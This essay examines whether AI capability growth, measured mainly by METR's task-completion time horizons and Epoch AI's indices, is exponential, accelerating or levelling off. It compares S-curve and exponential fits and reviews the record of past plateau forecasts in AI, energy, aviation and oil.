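Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task of length *t*, and *β* describes how sharply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half. A model with a horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.86 would succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The formula is an S-curve, but it relates one model's success to task length, so it has no bearing on whether progress over time will level off.

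The professionals were also new to the projects they worked on. On some of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

### Why METR fits an exponential

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, and the fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They trust the slope more than any single horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together.

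They also tried fitting a straight line to the time horizon in minutes, and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes new measurements, says it doesn't use a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing growth. Without such a sign, the fitted ceiling would depend too much on small differences in the data.

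In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The change moved many of the readings:

| Model | Horizon on original tasks, minutes | Horizon on newer tasks, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | 109 | not re-tested |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
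| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | not re-tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The readings for older models mostly went down and those for newer ones went up, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time measured from 2023 onward fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time measured from 2024 onward fell from 109 days to 89. Measured from 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept the old readings for models from before 2023. The growth rate therefore depends on both the choice of tasks and the starting year.

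### An S-curve that turned in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 models, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. The curve had a mean squared error of 27 square minutes, against 340 for METR's exponential, so it was typically off by about 5 minutes for each model and the exponential by about 18.

This result is less decisive than it looks, because measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the influence. A curve that puts GPT-4's horizon at 7 minutes when the reading is 3.5 is wrong by a factor of two, but this adds only about 12 square minutes to the total error. If the same curve is 20% off for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that adds about 1,200. With 15 models, a single miss of 71 minutes would account for the exponential's entire mean squared error of 340. METR instead minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an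 error of a factor of two counts equally at every length.

Damping reduces a logistic curve's proportional growth from the start, so the curve bends downwards everywhere on a logarithmic scale and has no inflection point. METR's readings bend upwards on that scale because their doubling time has shortened. A logistic curve can therefore fit the last few readings closely when they are plotted in minutes, but it gets the proportional growth of the earlier ones wrong.

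Ge, Bastani and Bastani also judged each curve on the same data used to fit it. A logistic curve has three adjustable constants and an exponential has two, so the logistic curve has an advantage in such a test even if it predicts no better. They acknowledge this and call the comparison with METR unfair because the two teams minimised different kinds of error. They say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and aren't offering a rigorous forecast themselves. Their conclusion allows for growth that is levelling off or "possibly linear".

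### Two S-curves multiplied together

They also built a second model from their hypothesis about reasoning. It treats capability as the product of a base component, which covers size and data, and a reasoning component, each with its own S-curve. In their fit, the base component has already levelled off and the reasoning component reaches its inflection point in June 2026.

A theorem about products of S-curves supports this model. Write σ(*x*) for the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), and multiply *k* copies of it whose inflection points are a distance *α* apart:

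*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − *α*) · σ(*x* − 2*α*) · … · σ(*x* − *kα*)

Each copy grows exponentially at a rate of about 1 well before its inflection point and hardly grows well after it. Proportional growth rates add when we multiply quantities, so the product grows at a rate roughly equal to the number of copies that haven't yet reached their inflection points. With three copies, the rate is about 3 at first, then 2, then 1, and the product levels off only after the last copy's inflection point. Ge, Bastani and Bastani prove upper and lower bounds on *f* that follow this pattern. Rapid growth therefore doesn't imply that every component is still growing, since all but one may have stopped.

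But the theorem fixes the number of components in advance, so a forecaster can't use it to predict when growth will end if researchers may still find another component. Growth in the theorem also slows each time a copy turns, whereas METR's trend sped up after reasoning models arrived. The two-component model gives each component its own rate, so it can reproduce this speed-up, but only if the reasoning component is much steeper than the base one. Ge, Bastani and Bastani say that substantial work is still needed to validate the assumption that the components multiply.

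They later turned the work into a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, with the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It keeps both claims about inflection points and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### What newer models did to the forecasts

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so we can estimate the ceiling from METR's measurements around 6 June 2025. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The halfway point was therefore a little over 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at roughly 200 minutes.

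METR had already published a higher reading than that. In December 2025, two months before the S-curve appeared, it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its web page with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. The fit apparently excludes this model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 173 minutes, so any smooth curve would miss the two readings by about 58 minutes each. Those misses alone would add about 450 to the mean squared error, far more than the reported 27.

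The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, too wide to rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes by itself. But on 20 February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours, or three and a half times the ceiling. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, puts the S-curve first in a list of mistaken forecasts of this kind because the next model released was so far above it.

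The later readings come from the newer tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the original ones. If the same was true of Claude Opus 4.6, its horizon on the original tasks would have been nearly eight hours, still more than twice the ceiling.

METR's original exponential was also too low, though by less than the S-curve. If o3's horizon of 121 minutes on the newer tasks had kept doubling every 207 days, the leading model in February 2026 would have had a horizon of about five and a half hours, less than half the measured value.

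The reasoning component's inflection point in June 2026 is harder to check. A logistic component's proportional growth rate has fallen to half its initial value by its inflection point, so if the base component had already stopped growing, the doubling time should have lengthened noticeably by the summer. METR's next major set of results was published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

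A 40-hour week is 12 times the ceiling of the single S-curve. The evidence against a turn in June is weaker, because a doubling time calculated over several years could hide a slowdown in the last few months. Astra came out only in September, and one or two models aren't enough to show whether growth has slowed.

### Trouble at the top of METR's range

METR's readings became less trustworthy just as they became most useful for this argument. No task in the newer suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. A model like Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at most of the tasks, so few remain to show where its success rate falls to one half. METR recalculated its horizon in several ways in March 2026:

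| Change to the calculation | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out the public tasks and correct for errors in the lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Counting the short tasks as successes makes the model's record strictly better, yet it shortens the horizon. METR's formula assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

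Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few public tasks that involve optimising a machine-learning program. Because the tasks are public, the model could have been trained on them, but Anthropic told METR that it wasn't, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that the difference just shows how much a handful of tasks can move the result.

Errors in the task lengths push the longest horizons up. According to METR, about 80% of single timed attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and researchers' estimates are less accurate. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR overestimated, just as the highest scores in a noisy exam include many lucky ones. To correct for this, METR adds artificial errors to the data, measures how much they lengthen the horizon, and extrapolates back to data without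 errors. METR is very unsure about the result and says the correction could reduce the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 60%.

METR also found a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves. Fixing it in March 2026 lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those for earlier models.

Most of these corrections shorten the newest horizons more than the older ones, so growth may have been somewhat slower than METR's chart shows. They could even make Claude Opus 4.6's horizon consistent with the S-curve. Taking the lowest figure in the table and removing the 55% effect of the newer tasks gives about 206 minutes, almost exactly the curve's ceiling. But that requires every correction to apply in full, and newer models have even longer horizons.

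When a test becomes too easy, scores usually flatten near the maximum. METR's horizon instead becomes very large and very imprecise as a model approaches success on every task, because it is an estimate of where a curve crosses 50%, and the crossing can lie beyond the longest task. METR has therefore warned since May 2026 that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. During those months the chart couldn't have clearly shown either a plateau or a further acceleration.

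### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests curves on data not used to fit them. The researchers used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index they built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the earliest data, which covered at least four or five models, and predicted the models that came later. Then they added one observation, fitted the curves again and made new predictions. They judged each curve mainly by its average error over the six months after the data ended. This procedure gives no automatic advantage to a curve with many adjustable constants, because matching the past too closely tends to make its predictions worse.

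The simplest curve was a straight line, which for METR's measure means exponential growth because the researchers had already taken the logarithm. The second was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The third was a single line that could change slope at a date the fitting program chose. The other five all bend upwards, and the most extreme is a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a definite date.

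Progress sped up on three of the four measures, compared with a single straight line from 2023. Across these three, the best predictions came from the pair of lines, which has a jump when reasoning models arrived and then a slope two to three times as steep. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact rate of growth. It tested the ranking by removing individual observations or blocks of data and checking whether a different curve then predicted best. It also tried four ways of choosing which AI models to include, and its main conclusions held in each.

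A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, showing no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under those limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

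None of the eight curves can level off at a ceiling. If progress had begun to slow, the line with a change of slope or the pair of lines could have fitted a gentler slope, but nothing more. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that progress sped up after 2024, and it makes a turn in mid-2025 less plausible, but it doesn't rule out an S-curve whose ceiling is still far away.

### How the measure decides the shape

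Some measures have to flatten even if the models keep improving steadily. Epoch AI built its mathematics index with a formula that gives the probability *p* of a correct answer as

*p* = σ(*a* · (*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* describes how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Take a benchmark made entirely of questions with *a* equal to 1, and suppose that ability rises by one unit a year:

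| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The score gains 23 points in the year after it passes 50% but only 7 points two years later, although ability rises by the same amount in both years. An S-curve fitted to these scores would have a ceiling of 100%, which is the benchmark's maximum score and gives no information about the model's limits. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. Kwa and colleagues designed the time horizon partly because benchmarks were saturating faster and faster, which made it hard to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

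The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around saturation by combining easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. On this index, progress over the past few years looks like two fairly straight stretches. According to Epoch AI, the slope rose by 90% in April 2024, while METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. The same models nevertheless make a gently rising line on the index and a steep exponential in minutes:

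| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Time horizon on newer tasks, minutes | Doublings of the horizon since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.6 | 60 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 121 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 320 | 6.5 |

Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly four points on the index. If the index rises by 12 points a year, the horizon doubles about three times and becomes about eight times as long. Both descriptions fit the same models, so calling progress "steady" doesn't necessarily contradict calling it "exponential".

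Neither minutes nor doublings are a natural unit of capability. Measured in minutes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 added about 400, more than all the progress from the first language models to Claude Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the same step was a little over one of the 14 since GPT-2. The logarithm is probably closer to what people mean by ability, since a long project usually consists of several shorter ones and its length multiplies with each level of difficulty. But someone who pays programmers by the hour may reasonably care about minutes.

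The intervals on Epoch AI's index also depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same logistic formula. A different formula could rank the models in nearly the same order while stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others. That would change the slope of the trend and the date when it appeared to bend.

The acceleration of 2024 could therefore come partly from the tests. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and they may separate strong models more finely than older benchmarks did. METR's suite also combines different kinds of test, with single-step tasks of under a minute and longer tasks from another collection. If the longer tasks distinguish more sharply between models, steady progress would seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long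 ones. WeirdML, which is a single test, showed no acceleration. That result fits this explanation, but it also fits Epoch AI's suggestion that companies trained less for the kind of task WeirdML uses.

An inflection point thus depends on the scale. Ge, Bastani and Bastani's curve has one in June 2025 when plotted in minutes, but none to date on a logarithmic scale. A true halt in progress would be easier to agree on, because every measure that still had room to rise would stop rising.

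### Tasks that software can't score

All these measures favour work with a clear right answer. To check whether this hides a slowdown, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the situation changed while the model worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their scores on both improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. Even those tasks were scored automatically, though, so the check covers only a limited range of messiness.

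In the November 2026 update, METR added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results measure ability at one time, so they can't show whether or how fast judgement is improving.

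Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from companies' internal data that real work gives a much flatter curve. From June to October 2026, the length of research task that OpenAI's models could complete inside the company at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than an extension of METR's trend predicts. He thinks automatically scored tests select for tidy problems and so exaggerate both the level and the growth of ability. The OpenAI data cover only four months at one company, and employees may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. But if his comparison is right, a forecaster who relies on METR's exponential could predict test results correctly and still greatly overestimate what models can do in the workplace.

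By contrast, another set of internal data suggests that progress has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and compared recent progress with the company's earlier rate. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison includes unreleased models, so it doesn't depend only on what Anthropic chose to release. The acceleration began four months after the S-curve's supposed inflection point, which is further evidence against that date.

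However, this index also consists of tasks that are easy to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. Outsiders can't examine this much further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

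## The record of past plateau calls

People predicted the end of fast trends long before Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data. Many of these predictions came too early, a few were right, and some plateaus arrived when hardly anyone expected them. The best-documented cases are outside AI.

### Solar power and birth rates

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes scenarios for solar power in its annual World Energy Outlook. Alexander puts these second in his list of mistaken forecasts in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, though he wrongly attributes them to a "World Energy Organization". In the agency's central scenario, annual solar installations would stay near their latest level, but actual installations kept growing rapidly. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point each year to match the new figures, then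 projected another nearly flat line. Flat annual installations still add to total capacity, so the agency was in effect predicting that exponential growth was about to become linear. Even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar power, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025).

The IEA says its scenarios aren't forecasts, and the central one included only policies that governments had already adopted or announced. This partly excuses its record, but companies that did make forecasts also underestimated solar growth. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* gives two examples from 2019. BloombergNEF expected the world to install between 124 and 157 gigawatts in 2021, and it installed about 175. Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to top out at 120 to 125 gigawatts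 through 2024. They reached about 135 in 2020 and about 600 in 2024.

The IEA modelled costs and policies rather than simply extending a curve. This is close to what Alexander recommends, but some of the IEA's inputs were wrong. In 2020 it updated its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects, and its expectations rose significantly. A few months later it raised its near-term forecasts again, as Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports.

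A plateau can also end a decline. United Nations demographers have repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, partly because very low rates had recovered somewhat in several European countries. In 2019 they projected about 1.1 children per woman for South Korea in the early 2020s, but the rate fell to 0.72 in 2023. It rose slightly the next year, so the levelling off may have begun. Alexander's chart shows countries where the UN's method did badly, but the UN's 1958 projection for the whole world was close. It projected a population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was a little under 6.2 billion.

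### The airspeed record

The record for aircraft that take off under their own power and carry a pilot shows a plateau that did come:

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed, km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet with afterburner | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet with bypass ducts | 3,332 |
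| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71A | Turbojet with bypass ducts | 3,530 |

Alexander describes the last generation as ramjets, which is only roughly right. At top speed, the Lockheed's engine sent part of its air around the turbojet's core and straight to the afterburner, so it worked partly like a ramjet.

The record rose 3.4-fold in the 20 years after the Meteor's flight. Another 20 years at that rate would have taken it to about 11,400 km/h in 1985. Instead it rose by 6% between 1965 and 1976 and hasn't changed since. Faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but it doesn't count for this record because a bomber carried it into the air. Governments had little reason to pay for a faster aircraft that would count.

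Airlines also failed to foresee a plateau in the speed of passenger jets. By 1969, 26 of them had reserved 122 of Boeing's planned supersonic airliners. Congress stopped funding the project in 1971, and Britain and France built only 20 Concordes. Airline passengers today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

### Hubbert's two oil forecasts

In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert forecast when US oil production would peak. He assumed that annual production would follow a bell-shaped curve, so that the total extracted over time would follow an S-curve. He took the S-curve's ceiling from geologists' estimates that the country would eventually produce between 150 and 200 billion barrels, rather than estimating it from production data. The lower figure put the peak at about 1965 and the higher one at about 1970, so raising the ceiling by a third delayed the peak by only about five years.

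According to the US Energy Information Administration, US oil production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day, about 17% above the height of Hubbert's curve. It fell to 5.0 million in 2008. Then it rose quickly, passed the 1970 record in 2018 and averaged 13.2 million in 2024.

The new oil came mostly from shale, a rock that holds oil too tightly for an ordinary well to extract. Companies drilled sideways through the shale and cracked it by forcing in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. They had used both techniques separately for decades. Combining them was a small variation on known ideas, but it produced enough oil to overturn one of the best-known successful forecasts of a peak.

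Hubbert also forecast that world production would peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, based on an estimated total of 1,250 billion barrels. Production in 2000 was about 25 billion barrels and still rising, and the world has since extracted more than his total. He used the same method for both forecasts, but the world forecast failed because his estimate of the total was far too low. His American estimate was good enough for the oil that companies then knew how to extract.

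The American forecast was right about the direction of production for most of the half-century after 1956, but it was wrong after 2008, when the shale boom increased production.

### Studies of many technologies

A few studies compare many technologies rather than relying on a handful of famous cases. In a 1992 study of disk drives, Clayton Christensen found that individual components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different times in different companies. Some companies decided that a component was near its limit and switched to a newer type, while others got far better performance from the old one. Companies that switched early gained no clear advantage. Christensen suggested that predicting a slowdown could cause one, because engineers stop working on a technology they think is finished.

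In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies from four markets. They found no single S-curve, and performance typically stayed flat for years and then jumped. A rival technology could overtake an older one and then lose the lead. For example, LCD monitors first beat cathode-ray monitors on screen resolution in 1996, then fell behind for a few years before retaking the lead for good in 2001.

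A larger study by Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested how well different curves predict. They hid the last five years of data for each of 25 technologies, such as light bulbs, printers and car batteries, and predicted those years from the earlier data. One of their methods, Step And Wait, estimates how long the next flat period will last and how large the next jump will be. Another assumes that performance won't change at all. They measured errors in logarithms, which convert to these factors:

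| Method | Typical error over five years |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.57-fold |
| Logistic curve | 1.31-fold |
| No change | 1.27-fold |
| Step And Wait | 1.22-fold |

So a forecaster who assumed no progress would have done slightly better than one who used a logistic curve, and much better than one who used an exponential. When the team added information such as a technology's age and its number of competitors, the exponential's error fell to about 1.35-fold, about the same as the logistic curve's.

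These technologies mostly improved slowly, though, whereas a forecast of no change for METR's time horizon would have been off several-fold within a year. The hidden data also all came from about the same five years, and the best-performing method was the team's own.

The lengths of the flat periods matter more for plateau calls. Sood and colleagues estimated the average wait between improvements for each of the 25 technologies. The median was about four and a half years, and the average for incandescent light bulbs was nearly 20. For most of the technologies, two or three years without improvement would therefore have been weak evidence of a plateau. These estimates are somewhat too long because they cover only products on sale, and a laboratory may improve a technology for years before selling anything.

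J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond had more success with simple trends in 2016. They studied the costs of 53 technologies and assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. Suppose a forecaster estimates the constant from *m* yearly changes and predicts the cost *τ* years ahead. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation *K*, the variance of the error is

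*K*² · (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend, which grows with every year the forecaster extends the trend. If *K* is 0.15 and the forecaster has five yearly changes, a typical error is about 18% after one year and 2.3-fold after ten. With 20 yearly changes, the ten-year error falls to about 1.8-fold.

Farmer and Lafond tested their forecasting method by making forecasts at many past dates, using only the data available at the time. The errors grew about as fast as their theory predicted, once the theory allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year. A forecaster who uses this method never has to announce a plateau, because the margin of error already includes slow spells. But Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that showed no clear improvement, so we can learn little from their results about how often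 progress stalls completely.

Sudden jumps can end a plateau as well as break a fast trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports on 37 trends and finds ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Measuring jumps in years makes them look larger after a slow period. If a record has been rising by one unit a century, a two-unit improvement counts as 200 years of progress.

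We can't estimate how often jumps occur from these ten events, because AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for technologies that seemed likely to have them. About a third of its trends had at least one large, clear jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies (24%) and supposes that a third of these might meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8% of the total. Even at 8%, it would be risky to assume that a flat trend will stay flat for decades.

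### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

Plateau calls in AI are older than language models. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks had severe limits, and doubted that more complex ones would do much better. That doubt was mistaken, but enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for over a decade. Christensen's explanation may apply here, since some of the slowdown probably came from researchers leaving the field and funders losing interest.

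The best-known recent plateau call is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns from scale. He pointed out that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, and that they describe how well a model predicts words, which may not measure understanding. DeepMind had found that models larger than GPT-3 improved little on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Google had found that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. In a contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, a program based on hand-written rules had beaten the best deep-learning entries by about three to one.

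Language models improved greatly over the following year. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 had scored 44% and DeepMind's larger Gopher had scored 60%. GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023. Marcus was wrong if he meant that larger models were about to stop improving on most tests.

Parts of his argument held up better. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, before its training on human preferences, was only slightly more truthful than GPT-3.5 on one standard test, and that most of the gain came from that training. This fits his claim that size alone wouldn't make models trustworthy. He also wanted systems that combine neural networks with components that explicitly manipulate symbols. Today's models often write and run programs to solve problems, which is arguably a version of this, though they are still neural networks at the core.

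Marcus later described the essay to Communications of the ACM as explaining why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as broadly capable as people. This claim is much harder to refute than the claim that a wall is approaching, because it has no date and is consistent with any amount of progress short of that goal.

### Disappointment with larger models

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that larger pre-training runs were improving models less than companies had hoped. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and some employees thought it wasn't reliably better at programming. Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,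 replied on social media that there was no wall.

At a conference that December, Sutskever explained his reasoning. Computing power was still growing, but the supply of data wasn't, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI, said the field had reached "peak data" and predicted that pre-training as people knew it would end. He expected other methods to replace it, and suggested that these might include artificial data and more computation at the time of answering.

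OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By the company's own figures, it was clearly better than GPT-4o but well behind o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 31% | 38% | 61% |

OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within five months. The reports therefore fairly described what larger pre-training runs were then worth to OpenAI. But anyone who concluded that AI would level off was wrong, because reasoning training was already raising scores much faster and at lower cost.

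Pre-training may not have reached its limit. Scaling laws predict that each tenfold increase in compute will reduce a model's error by a modest amount, so part of the disappointment may have come from expecting more than that. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, one of the project's leaders said the improvement over the previous version was the largest his team had seen, and credited both better pre-training and better later training.

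### The reaction to GPT-5

Altman introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 by comparing it to an expert with a doctorate. Charts in the launch presentation had obvious errors, and the software that chose which version of the model answered each question failed on the first day. Users found mistakes a child could have spotted. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether AI would get much better than this, and Marcus called the model overhyped and underwhelming.

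GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but only three points above o3, which was less than four months old when GPT-5 came out. Many people had expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and they were disappointed partly because OpenAI had spread the progress since GPT-4 over several releases.

GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger training runs still improved models, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a longer time horizon than GPT-5 even by METR's lowest estimate, which doesn't fit the idea that progress had stopped in August.

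### Calls made in 2026

The most specific plateau call of 2026 was an S-curve with a turning point in June 2025, and newer models soon passed its ceiling. Other sceptics have avoided dates. Years of further progress on tests would be compatible with both LeCun's claim that language models aren't a viable path to human-like intelligence and Naam's argument that progress on real work has been much slower.

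In 2025, Epoch AI forecast more cautiously that the rapid growth of reasoning training could slow within about a year. It based this on the compute available for such training, and allowed that progress could continue at a slower pace.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

People who expected rapid progress have made equally confident mistakes. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. After its Watson system won a television quiz in 2011, IBM promoted it as a revolution in medicine, and later sold off parts of the business.

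Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Marcus wrote in 2022 that AI hadn't replaced a single radiologist. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since said that he meant only reading images and got the timing wrong. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, so software that matched them at reading scans wouldn't necessarily replace them.

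Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the next year. Tesla had none in 2020. Musk and Hinton both assumed that a system that handled most cases well would soon handle the rest. A forecaster can correctly predict rising test scores and still be badly wrong about how soon they will transform an industry.

### Judging the record fairly

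Alexander's list has three mistaken plateau calls because he was looking for mistaken ones. Successful calls are less entertaining and easier to forget. Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, made a successful one in 2001, when he warned that if chips kept getting faster in the same way, they would soon produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. At about the same time, others at Intel expected a clock speed of 10 gigahertz by 2011. Intel's fastest chips reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and only about 6 gigahertz in 2023. Clock speed had plateaued, but overall performance continued to rise because designers put several processors on each chip.

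One way to judge a call is to compare it with Alexander's fallback rule that a trend should last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest mathematical form, if a trend has lasted *T* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

A trend that has lasted seven years has a 7/9 chance of lasting two more, so it has a 22% chance of ending within those two years, which is the figure Alexander gives for AI.

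Hubbert did better than this rule. In 1956, American oil production had been growing for 97 years, so the rule gives only a 13% chance of a peak within 14 years. Hubbert forecast one anyway, because he had an independent estimate of how much oil there was. The rule would also have done badly for the airspeed record. In 1965, the official record had been rising for 59 years, so the rule gives a 75% chance of at least 20 more years of growth.

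Under the rule, the failed calls about AI look less foolish. If the trend began in 2019, it was about three years old when Marcus wrote, and its chance of lasting until the end of 2026 was about 38%, so the outcome was only mildly surprising. The later calls were about the same trend. A single long run of progress would make all of them wrong, so they aren't independent tests of whether people can recognise a plateau.

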